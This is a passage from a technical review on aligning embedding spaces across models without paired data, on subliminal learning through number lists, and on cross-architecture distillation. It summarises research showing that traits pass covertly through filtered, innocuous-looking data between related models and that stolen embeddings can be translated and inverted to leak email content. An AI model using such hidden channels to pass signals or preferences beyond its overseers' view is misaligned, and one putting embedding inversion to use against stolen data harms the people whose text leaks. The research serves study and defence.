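The distance-preserving loss rules out errors that the others allow. Suppose that F swaps the regions for texts about dogs and texts about cars, and G swaps them back. The translated vectors would still look genuine as a set if there were equally many texts of each kind, and every embedding would return to its starting point. But the dog texts would now be at the wrong distances from texts about cats, and the distance-preserving loss would penalize this unless the dog and car texts were equally far from the cat texts to begin with.

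### Results on text, medical records and CLIP

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. Each passage was 64 tokens long, and no passage was in both sets. The test was to find the correct vector among 8,192 candidates:

| Source → target | Test text | Cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
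|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | Wikipedia | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Granite → GTE | Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| E5 → GTR | Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.6 |
| Granite → GTR | Medical records | 0.74 | 0.60 | 23 |
| Granite → GTE | Medical records | 0.85 | 0.08 | 346 |
| CLIP → Granite | Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.72 | 4.5 |
| CLIP → GTE | Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.00 | 2,679 |
| GTE → CLIP | Wikipedia | 0.62 | 0.00 | 3,233 |
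| E5 → CLIP | Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2,568 |

On Wikipedia text, top-1 accuracy was at least 0.82 for every pair of text-only models with different backbones. The translator never saw a matching pair, so this is strong evidence that the spaces have similar shapes. Translation also worked between GTE and a much larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, with an accuracy of 0.92 in one direction and 0.88 in the other. That test had only 1,024 candidates, and the translator took 20 days to train.

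The same translators did much worse on patient records, where top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.60 for models with different backbones. A mean rank of 346 out of 8,192 is still far better than chance, so the translated vectors were usually in roughly the right region. Patient records share much of their vocabulary and format, so telling them apart probably requires finer distinctions than separating passages on unrelated subjects.

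The strong hypothesis, as Jha and colleagues state it, does not cover CLIP, because CLIP learned partly from images. Translation between CLIP and GTE or E5 failed almost completely, but translation from CLIP to Stella reached 0.61 and from Stella to CLIP 0.31. Stella's vectors can be matched to those of GTE and E5 almost perfectly even without translation, so one could presumably get from CLIP to GTE by way of Stella. The failures with GTE and E5 therefore look more like failures of training than evidence that the spaces are too different.

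Training was generally unreliable, and Jha and colleagues report results from the best of several starting points. When they trained 15 translators for a fixed time between two models with different backbones, only 3 reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.80, compared with 14 of 15 for two models with the same backbone.

Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. For translation from GTE to GTR with a million GTR embeddings, top-1 accuracy was 0.92 with 500,000 GTE embeddings, 0.81 with 50,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. An attacker who had stolen only 10,000 embeddings would therefore get almost nothing from this method.

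Jha and colleagues also removed parts of the method for GTE to GTR. Without the distance-preserving loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the common space, top-1 accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.00. They conclude that each part is essential, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Their tally of trained models seems to allow only one full run for each of the five variants, including one that merely lacked tuned settings. If each run had a 12 in 15 chance of failing anyway, all five would fail about a third of the time. (Full runs may fail less often, since they train for longer.)

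To show the risk to privacy, Jha and colleagues used an existing method to reconstruct text from the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstruction revealed something about the original for 80% of the emails. This was a lenient test, because any leaked information counted. One reconstruction turned an email about the day's trades into a vague phrase about future transactions, but kept the recipient's first name.

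### High cosine without retrieval

The CLIP rows show that a high average cosine does not guarantee that the correct vector is the nearest. The average cosine was 0.75 both from CLIP to GTE and from GTE to GTR, but the correct vector was practically never the nearest in the first case and was the nearest 91% of the time in the second.

The reason is that a model's embeddings often share a large common part. Let v₁ to v_n be the target model's vectors, all of length 1, and let m be their average. Imagine a translator that ignores its input and always returns m, rescaled to length 1. Its average cosine with the correct vectors is

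(1/n) Σᵢ (m · vᵢ) / ‖m‖ = (m · m) / ‖m‖ = ‖m‖

So this useless translator's score equals the length of the average vector. Dar estimates that this vector makes up 30 to 70% of the length of the embeddings in these models. The share may be even higher for GTE, because Jha and colleagues' baseline reached a cosine of 0.85 from CLIP to GTE, 0.10 higher than vec2vec, although it also failed to find the right text.

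Subtracting the average vector first removes this effect and makes the cosines much lower. From GTR to E5, vec2vec had a cosine of 0.83 and a top-1 accuracy of 0.84. Dar's own method, which subtracts the average, had a cosine of only 0.49 for the same pair but a top-1 accuracy of 0.98. After centring, unrelated texts have cosines near 0, so 0.49 is well above the cosine of a typical wrong match. Cosines from papers that prepare their vectors differently are therefore not comparable.

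### mini-vec2vec: matching clusters instead of texts

Dar's mini-vec2vec searches directly for a rotation, without adversarial training. Even two separate samples of texts should cover the same themes, so when each model's embeddings are clustered, the sport cluster in one model should correspond to the sport cluster in the other.

The method first centres the embeddings, scales them to length 1, and divides each model's set into 20 clusters. The average vector of a cluster is its centroid. Let S^A and S^B be the tables of cosines between centroids in the two models. The task is to find the matching π that maximises

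Σᵢⱼ S^A_ij · S^B_π(i)π(j)

This is a quadratic assignment problem, because the value of matching one centroid depends on how all the others are matched. In the three-word example, counting each pair once, the correct matching scores 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and swapping dog and car lowers the score to 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. There are only six ways to match three items but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match 20 centroids, so Dar uses a local search that starts from one matching and keeps swapping centroids as long as the score improves. He runs it from 30 starting points and keeps the best result.

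A single matching often contains mistakes, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times. The matched centroids serve as anchors, and each embedding's relative representation consists of its similarities to these 30 × 20 = 600 anchors. Dar pairs each embedding from A with the average of the 50 most similar embeddings from B, then uses Procrustes to fit an orthogonal map to these artificial pairs.

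The first map is rough, with average cosines between 0.22 and 0.44. To refine it, the method translates a sample of 10,000 embeddings and pairs each with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in B's space. It then fits a new map to these pairs and blends it with the old one. It repeats this 50 to 100 times and finishes with one adjustment based on 500 larger groups of texts.

Dar tested the method on the same five text models and the same source of text as Jha and colleagues. The accuracies below are for models with different backbones:

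| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts per model | 1,000,000 | about 26,000 |
| Computing | 1 to 7 days on a graphics card | under 10 minutes on an ordinary processor |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Type of map | nonlinear network | approximately a rotation |

Results hardly varied between repeated runs, except for the pair GTR and GTE. For that pair, the method often converged to a worse solution until Dar used 30 clusters instead of 20. Even the worse runs had a top-1 accuracy of about 0.90. But Dar could identify them only because he had the correct pairs for testing, which an attacker would not have.

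In both papers, the two sets of texts were random samples from one collection, so the same topics occurred in the same proportions. Someone with a stolen database would have to guess what its documents are about and find similar ones. If the guess is wrong, some clusters will have no counterpart in the other set.

### What a linear solution implies

Dar's result shows that translating between these models does not require an elaborate common space, such as the universal representation that Jha and colleagues say vec2vec has to discover. After centring, a near-rotation is enough to fit one model's embeddings to the other's. As with any rotation, this works only because the models already largely agree on which texts are similar.

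This supports the strong hypothesis for a narrow group of models. All five are text encoders with 109 to 278 million parameters that output one vector per passage. None of this work translates the hidden states of individual tokens.

The translations are also imprecise. For models with different backbones, the final cosines between translated and true vectors, after centring, were between 0.49 and 0.60. The square of the cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along its translation, so the translations account for only about a quarter to a third of what distinguishes the target vectors from their average. This is enough to identify one text among 8,192, but a network given these vectors as input would receive something quite different from the vectors it was trained on. Without the same cosines for a rotation fitted on true pairs, it is unclear how much of the error comes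 from the missing pairs and how much from real differences between the models.

Some pairs of networks have embedding spaces that no rotation can closely align. Syrota and colleagues trained autoencoders on small pictures of clothing, using different assumptions about how the vectors should be distributed. Between two of these networks, the best rotation fitted on true pairs found the correct picture among 10,000 only 7% of the time, while a flexible map fitted on the same pairs found it 99.8% of the time.

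Their unpaired method reached 87% by measuring the distance between two vectors as how much the reconstructed picture changes as one moves from one vector to the other. This distance can be the same in two autoencoders even when they arrange their vectors quite differently. But computing it requires decoders that turn vectors back into inputs, which search models do not normally have, and the method has so far only joined spaces with the same number of dimensions.

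### Later tests

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, reran vec2vec and mini-vec2vec on Natural Questions with ten pairs of text models. They measured error as the average share of candidates closer to the translated vector than the correct one is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The error was 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.41 for vec2vec. The mean ranks Jha and colleagues published for vec2vec correspond to errors of about 0.0005 or less.

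The results probably differ because Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs, while Schnaus and colleagues averaged all of theirs. If four in five runs end up near random, as Jha and colleagues' own test of different backbones suggests, the average error will be about 0.4. The rerun therefore confirms that vec2vec is unreliable but doesn't show that its published translations were wrong. Dar's result held up much better.

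Schnaus and colleagues also developed an improved version of mini-vec2vec, called GeoWarP, and applied it to images and text. GeoWarP uses a stronger solver for the quadratic assignment problem, which made more difference than any other change. It then alternates between matching individual vectors one to one and refitting the rotation. They tested 21 combinations of an image model and a language model on photographs and captions from MS COCO, a standard dataset. The average error was 0.154 for GeoWarP and 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec mostly performed close to random.

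An error of 0.154 means that among 10,000 captions, about 1,540 are closer to the translated photograph than its own caption is. A CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs has an error of 0.0006. The unpaired translation typically identifies the kind of scene or object but misses the details, as one would expect if image and language models share only coarse categories. The translation still does much better than chance, even when the photographs and captions come from different collections, in which case the error is 0.236.

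Rotations fitted without known pairs work well for image classifiers on simple tasks. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) rotated one network's vectors step by step until their dense regions overlapped with those of the other network. They stitched together pairs of separately trained networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the stitched network's accuracy was 72.8% with no known pairs and 73.5% with a rotation fitted on 1,024 pairs. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 31.2% and 34.5%. For CLIP embeddings and word vectors, the method often still needed some pairs.

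### Knowing whether a translation is right

Someone with no pairs at all cannot measure top-1 accuracy and needs another way to recognise a good translation. Narayanaswamy and colleagues start from 50 random rotations and keep the one with the best overlap. They report that a high overlap usually goes with a good translation. This can fail when the data are nearly symmetric, as with the mirrored faces, which fitted almost as well as the correct ones.

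Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA predicts fairly well whether two spaces are similar enough for their method to work. Across pairs of models from fields including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, it explained 69% of the variation in the method's success. But computing CKA requires paired data, and they know of no reliable way to predict success from unpaired vectors alone.

It is also unclear whether larger commercial models are similar enough. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the distances between texts in a Mistral embedding model with those in an OpenAI model. The two models' distances had a correlation above 0.8 for texts that were close together, but almost 0 for texts far apart. This looks like a problem for mini-vec2vec, which starts by matching distant clusters.

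The two findings may be compatible. Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each narrow range of distances, and within a narrow range even small disagreements can hide a general trend. A centroid in Dar's experiments also averages more than a thousand texts, which cancels out much of the disagreement about individual texts. But the two studies also used different models, and testing mini-vec2vec on the Mistral and OpenAI models would provide better evidence than either argument.

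Chen and colleagues use a few known pairs to find the documents shared by two databases that overlap only partly and use different embedding models. They describe each vector by its distances to small sets of anchors, match the descriptions, and turn the most reliable matches into new anchors. Starting from 15 pairs, they found over 90% of the shared documents in a collection of financial questions encoded by the Mistral and OpenAI models.

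A few pairs also greatly improve translation between images and text. With up to 20 pairs of photographs and captions, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's, because the competitors had to infer the map mostly from those pairs. The competitors that matched GeoWarP's zero-pair result needed between 100 and 500 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, an ordinary orthogonal map was nearly as accurate as GeoWarP.

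## How much shared pretrained weights matter

Three of the text models that Jha and colleagues tested, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on BERT and needed almost no translation between them. Shared pretrained weights are common because developers release pretrained networks and other people fine-tune copies of them (train them further) for chat, code or search. If vectors can pass only between models with this shared origin, two companies that trained their models separately cannot use vectors as messages. Most research on shared origins had other aims, such as blending the weights of two networks or explaining how one language model can pick up another's preferences from lists of numbers, but the results are also relevant to translation.

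### Why fine-tuned copies keep their coordinates

Suppose that unit 17 in some layer of a pretrained network responds to dogs. Its output is σ(w · x), where w is the unit's list of incoming weights and x is the vector from the layer below. Two groups fine-tune copies of the network, which changes w to w + d₁ in one copy and to w + d₂ in the other. For the same x, the sums inside σ then differ by

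(w + d₁) · x − (w + d₂) · x = (d₁ − d₂) · x

This is small if both changes are small compared with w, so unit 17 still responds mostly to dogs in both copies. (The layers below have changed as well, so x also differs slightly between the copies, and the differences can build up with depth.)

Fine-tuning could in principle reorder the units, but exchanging units 17 and 40, for example, would not improve the network's predictions, and a gradual exchange would pass through networks in which both units respond to a mixture of two things. Similarly, if changing the weights to rotate the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component in that direction. This argument holds only approximately for Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Over a long run the coordinates do drift, as they did between McCann's early and late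 snapshots of one Pythia run.

### Blending the weights of two networks

Averaging the weights of two networks with the same design is one way to test whether they have kept common coordinates. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the blends are

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α between 0 and 1

The networks are linearly mode connected if every blend of their weights has about as low an error as the two originals. Otherwise, error rises somewhere between them, and this rise is called a barrier. A barrier can arise when, for example, one network's first unit responds to dogs and its second to cars, while the other network has them the other way round. Halfway between the two networks, both units have the same incoming weights, so the layers above can no longer distinguish dogs from cars.

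The term "linear mode connectivity" comes from Frankle and colleagues' 2020 experiments, in which image classifiers with identical starting weights usually had a barrier of higher error between them unless they had also shared the first part of training. Sharing only a random start therefore does little to keep networks connected. Fine-tuned copies of one model are more likely to stay connected because they separate only after pretraining. However, fine-tuning also changes the data and often the task, both of which Frankle and colleagues kept the same.

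*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2022) tested whether the barrier between separately trained networks exists only because their units are in a different order. The method matches each unit of one network with a unit of the other, for example by pairing units that respond alike to the same images, then reorders the second network and blends the two. For very wide ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, the barrier almost disappeared, but narrower networks still had one. Matching units by their responses is the Procrustes problem, except that W may only reorder a vector's entries, not rotate the vector in other ways.

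Reordering dimensions is not enough to align the residual streams of two transformers, because they can also differ by a rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* accounts for both and reports low or no loss barriers between separately trained GPT-2 models. So networks that don't share pretrained weights can sometimes be brought into common coordinates, which fine-tuned copies of one model have from the start, but this requires finding the right map, and these methods also need two networks of the same design.

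### GTE, E5 and Stella without a translator

Jha and colleagues matched the vectors of GTE, E5 and Stella, which share a backbone, without any translation and with a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. For pairs of models with different backbones, the accuracy was 0.00. The mean rank of the correct vector among 8,192 candidates was at most 1.03 for pairs with the same backbone and between 4,080 and 4,209 for the others. Random guessing would give a mean rank of about 4,096.

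"Backbone" could mean BERT's trained weights or only its design, but for E5 it means the trained weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, started the base version from the published weights of bert-base-uncased. They then trained it for 20,000 steps of 32,768 text pairs each and fine-tuned it on labelled data, so the added training was far more than a light adjustment.

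Jha and colleagues list BERT as the backbone of GTE and Stella, but they don't specify whether the models started from BERT's weights or only share its design. The model card for the Stella series, *stella-base-zh* (2023), lists an English model that could be the one they tested, judging by its size and date. According to the card, the first Chinese models started from the weights of another series, Piccolo, but it doesn't give the starting weights for the English model.

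The matches are better evidence of a common source than the labels are. McCann's nine copies of Pythia-70m have the same design and tokenizer, yet the maps between them are about as far from the identity as random rotations. Granite's backbone is RoBERTa, which closely follows BERT's design but began from its own random weights. Granite's untranslated vectors have cosines of only 0.01 to 0.02 with those of GTE, E5 and Stella. Since sharing a design does not give models the same coordinates, GTE, E5 and Stella must have got their matching coordinates from a common source.

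Shared BERT weights are the obvious explanation for the matches, but knowledge distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, could also explain Stella's. Stella's model card mentions distillation, and a model that learns to reproduce another model's vectors acquires that model's coordinates, whatever weights it started from. The card does not name the model Stella imitated or describe what Stella had to reproduce, so the matches show that the models share coordinates but do not quite prove that they started from the same weights.

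Translating between these related models can even make search results worse. In one test, Jha and colleagues searched 2,673 disease descriptions for the ten whose vectors were closest to that of a patient record, counting a success if at least one was correct. With records embedded by GTE and descriptions by E5, the success rate was 63% with untranslated vectors and 37% after vec2vec. The untranslated vectors did better for all six pairings of the three models. The translators were trained on Wikipedia text, so on medical text they presumably introduced larger errors than they removed.

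### Steering vectors in a model and its fine-tuned copy

Steering vectors can test whether the same holds inside language models. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's hidden states while it runs, in order to change its behaviour, for example to make it talk about cats. Researchers usually compute one by averaging the hidden states with and without a prompt such as "You love cats" and taking the difference. If a fine-tuned copy had different coordinates, a vector from one model would have no particular meaning in the other.

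Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on number lists generated by the same model when it was prompted to love a particular animal. They measured how fine-tuning shifted the copy's average hidden state, then added this shift to the original model. This made the original model express the preference much more often, without any fine-tuning. The shift pointed in nearly the same direction as the steering vector from the animal prompt. For copies trained on neutral numbers, the shift's cosine with that vector was only about 0.1.

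Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got a similar result with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They added a steering vector for cats at one layer while the original model wrote numbers, then fine-tuned a copy on those numbers. The copy's hidden states shifted in the direction of the vector, most strongly at the layer where it was added.

These comparisons make sense only if the original and the copy have nearly the same coordinates. However, both groups trained small low-rank adapters, which limit how the weights can change, on 10,000 to 30,000 short examples. Turning a base model into a finished chat model takes much more training, so a steering vector may transfer less well between those two.

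### Subliminal learning and its theorem

The number lists in these experiments come from work by Cloud and colleagues, who described subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the preference, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student also came to prefer owls. The lists are ordinary text rather than vectors, but they seem to carry information that only a closely related model can use. This makes subliminal learning a sensitive test of how much two models share.

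Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the teacher's initial weights. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. The student trains to reproduce the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which need not have anything to do with the trait. Let J be the table of slopes (the Jacobian) that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in those outputs. At the start, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

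Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

and therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to the teacher's change, whatever the inputs. If the teacher acquired its trait by a gradient step on some loss, Δ_T points directly down the slope of that loss, and the student's step lowers the same loss or leaves it unchanged. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and its outputs also differ from the teacher's because the two started from different weights. The product can then have either sign, so the student isn't guaranteed to pick up the trait.

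The theorem covers one small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested it over a whole training run. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, where chance is 10%.

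The student's steps were barely aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition (average cosine 0.0075), but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

Shared weights do not guarantee noticeable transfer, because JΔ_T is close to zero when the teacher's change barely affects the outputs the student sees. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, mainly study quantum networks but include ordinary ones for comparison. They trained a network on digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same trained weights and matched only the teacher's outputs for digits. A small fully connected network picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and two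 convolutional networks picked up almost none of it.

### Is shared ancestry necessary?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and several later explanations treat shared starting weights as essential. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the theorem for the digit experiment and reports that transfer there strictly requires shared starting weights.

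Hadley and Gultepe also conclude that, in language models, the signal depends on arbitrary quirks of the weights, which unrelated models do not share. When they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers conveyed the preference through meaningful associations, such as cats and nine lives. The experiment shows that quirks of the weights help, but it does not rule out other ways for the preference to transfer.

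The theorem doesn't rule out weak transfer between unrelated models either, because it gives a sufficient condition for transfer, not a necessary one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for such transfer by training thousands of students. They used two groups of small language models, Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo with one billion, in which some models share initial weights or training data and others do not.

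The trait was a preference for an animal, measured as the probability that the student gives to the animal's name after a suitable prompt. For every student, Tang and colleagues trained a matched control on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They counted the students whose probability was higher than that of every control. If the best control gave "owl" a probability of 3%, for example, only students above 3% counted. A student's gain is its own probability minus that of its matched control, in percentage points. The median gains below cover only the students that beat every control:

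| Teacher and student share | Pythia: beat every control | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: beat every control | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "training data" means the order of the data, since all the Pythia models learned from the same collection. For OLMo, it means the collection itself. In the last row for Pythia, 5,010 students beat every control. If the teacher's preference made no difference, that number would exceed 586 only one time in twenty. Transfer therefore occurs between models that began from different random weights.

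It also occurs between models that could not have shared weights. Between the 160M and 410M sizes of Pythia, only 18% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 1.9 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% did, and their median gain was 2.5 points.

The medians exaggerate the typical effect because they exclude students that failed to beat the controls, which made up 81% of the Pythia students in the last row. They are also a poor guide to small differences between rows. For example, Pythia models that shared only the data order had a larger median gain than those that shared neither, but a slightly smaller proportion of them beat the controls. The large differences are more credible. Sharing the whole pretrained model helped far more than sharing its initial random weights, which fits Frankle and colleagues' results on blending.

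Shared initial weights gave a clear advantage in Pythia but none in OLMo. OLMo models that shared only a training collection did better on both measures than those that shared initial weights, and even models that shared neither had a slightly higher median gain. Perhaps training on different collections makes the OLMo models differ so much that their shared initial weights no longer matter, whereas the Pythia models saw the same texts in a different order. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

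### What passes between unrelated models

When lists of numbers convey a preference to a model with different coordinates, part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, these lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo they produced only 5 to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's lists removed most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the importance of frequencies varies widely between models.

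In a second experiment, which gave clearer results, the student model generated ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With this more detailed training signal, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including Pythia with another OLMo model and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage.

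But the teacher's probabilities also cover the names of animals, which have the same meaning in every model with a compatible tokenizer. Tang and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Most of the original transfer between these two sizes apparently came from the ordinary meanings of tokens they share.

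This may also explain why the student and teacher must have the same starting weights in the digit experiment. Tokens at least have the same meaning in two language models, but the three extra outputs have no meaning outside one particular set of weights. A student with different weights therefore shares nothing with the teacher that would let it learn from those outputs.

Tang and colleagues' experiments are a limited guide to practice. The traits were simple preferences for animals, trees and colours, most of the models were tiny, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Transfer also depended on more than how closely related the models were. Across checkpoints of one Pythia run, its strength was close to the product of two numbers, one for how well the teacher's checkpoint transmits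 a preference and one for how well the student's checkpoint acquires it, with a correction for how close the two checkpoints are in training.

### Precondition or matter of degree

In practice, one model's vectors can be used in another without translation only if the two models share pretrained weights, unless one was deliberately trained to reproduce the other's vectors. Untranslated search works among GTE, E5 and Stella, which share a backbone, but fails completely between models with different backbones. Sharing only the random starting weights is probably not enough, because networks can diverge early in training.

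A learned map can work between models that don't share pretrained weights, but it tends to work better between models that do. On Wikipedia text, vec2vec worked well even between text models with different backbones. A shared backbone mattered more on patient records, where top-1 accuracy was 0.46 to 1.00 among GTE, E5 and Stella, which have the same one, but never above 0.60 between models with different backbones. A map between models with shared weights has smaller differences to correct, which leaves less room for error on unfamiliar text. However, these three models also share a design, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the weights.

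Sharing pretrained weights matters more than coming from the same developer. Two companies that fine-tuned the same open-weight model could probably exchange hidden states with little or no translation, but a single company's small and large models usually need a map between their hidden states, because networks of different widths cannot simply be copies of one another.

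## Distilling features between different architectures

Two networks that share no weights can also become more compatible through knowledge distillation, in which a student network, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate a frozen teacher. Engineers mostly use distillation to get an accurate small model and don't care whether its hidden states match the teacher's. But many have tried to transfer hidden states between networks of very different designs, and their successes and failures give some idea of what such networks have in common.

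### Imitating outputs and imitating features

The simplest kind of distillation uses only the teacher's outputs. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose that a teacher looks at a photograph of a dog and gives dog, cat and car the logits 6, 3 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. Dividing the logits by a temperature of τ = 3 first gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which makes it much clearer that the photograph looks more like a cat than a car. The student minimises

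H(y, P_S) + λ H(P_T^τ, P_S^τ)

where y is the correct label, P_S and P_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, the superscript marks the softened versions, and λ sets the weight of the imitation. H is the cross-entropy, which for a given target is smallest when the student's probabilities equal it.

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, added a target from inside the teacher. They chose one hidden layer in each network and minimised

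½ ‖h_T(x) − r(h_S(x))‖²

where h_T(x) and h_S(x) are the teacher's and student's hidden states for the input x, and r is a small trainable layer called the projector. The projector is needed because the student's layer is usually narrower than the teacher's. Training has two stages. The student's early layers and r first learn to reproduce the teacher's hidden state, and then the whole student learns from the labels and the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a student with 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6%, compared with 90.2% for its teacher with 9 million. The student was much deeper than the teacher, and its 11th layer imitated the teacher's 2nd. Very deep networks were hard to train at the time. When Romero and colleagues used the labels instead of the teacher's hidden state as the target in the first stage, the student failed to learn in the second, even with the teacher's outputs to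 guide it there.

If the student were frozen, minimising this loss over r would be direct matching, as in model stitching. Distillation also changes the student's weights, so a low final loss does not show that the networks were similar before distillation. Nor does the student have to adopt the teacher's coordinates. If the student had model A's vectors from the three-word example and the teacher had model B's, r could learn the rotation (x, y) → (−y, x), and the loss would be zero without any change to the student. The loss changes the student only where r cannot make up the difference. Engineers normally discard r after training, but if they kept it, they could use it to translate from the student's space to the teacher's.

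### Where feature matching breaks down

FitNets was designed for convolutional networks, whose hidden states are grids of vectors. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them as a sequence of tokens, often with an extra token that collects information for classification. An MLP model also starts from patches but mixes them with fully connected layers. One can rearrange tokens into a grid, but the contents still differ because the layers combine information differently. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only in later layers, while a transformer can do so from the first layer.

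Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *One-for-All*, compared the three designs using CKA. Two networks of the same design were similar at corresponding depths. But the layers of MobileNetV2, a convolutional network, resembled only the shallow layers of a transformer and an MLP model, and those two also differed considerably from each other. If the student has nothing like the teacher's deep layers, matching the two networks stage by stage asks it to compute something foreign to its design. (A low CKA does not rule out a good linear map, so this evidence is only suggestive.)

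Li, Wang and colleagues (*Fuse Before Transfer*, 2024) blame the squared error as well, because it compares the networks' responses position by position. If the teacher responds to a dog across the whole image and the student responds only where the dog is, the loss is large even though both have detected the dog.

The best-known failure is on CIFAR-100. A small transformer called Swin-P reached 72.6% without a teacher, 76.4% when it learned from the outputs of the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and only 24.1% with FitNets. Across the twelve pairs that Hao and colleagues tested on this dataset, FitNets lowered the students' accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. However, the three pairs with a ConvNeXt teacher account for more than the whole loss, and students in the other nine pairs gained an average of 1.6 points. On ImageNet, the result also depended on the choice of convolutional teacher:

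| Teacher → student | Student alone | Output distillation | FitNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DeiT-T (transformer) | 72.2% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T → DeiT-T | 72.2% | 74.0% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 → ResMLP (MLP model) | 76.7% | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T → ResMLP | 76.7% | 76.8% | 74.7% |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are both convolutional, so the gap between convolutional networks and other designs cannot be the whole explanation. Hao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50's small filters capture local texture that patch-based students tend to miss. This would explain why ResNet-50 is a good teacher, but not why ConvNeXt is such a bad one.

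### One-for-All: comparing class predictions

Hao and colleagues divide the student into four stages and attach a small classifier to the end of each to predict classes from the hidden state there. All four classifiers learn to match the teacher's final predictions and are not needed after training. Because the method uses none of the teacher's hidden states, it is output distillation applied at four depths of the student.

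They also change the loss to emphasise the correct class c when the teacher is confident about it:

−(1 + p_T(c))^γ log p_S(c) − Σ p_T(k) log p_S(k)

where the sum runs over the other classes k. With γ = 1 this is ordinary distillation. With γ = 1.4, the weight on the correct class rises from 1.9 to 2.5 if the teacher gives that class a probability of 0.9, but only from 1.3 to 1.4 if the probability is 0.3.

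One-for-All beat every earlier method in the comparison on all twelve CIFAR-100 pairs, by 0.3 to 8 points. On ImageNet, the margins were all below 0.8 points, and the classifiers at intermediate stages contributed little. A ResNet-18 student with a DeiT-T teacher reached 70.6% accuracy when only the last layer learned from the teacher and 71.3% with all four classifiers. For a DeiT-T student with a ResNet-50 teacher, adding FitNets to One-for-All raised accuracy from 75.7% to 76.6%, so the teacher's hidden states contained useful information that its class predictions lacked.

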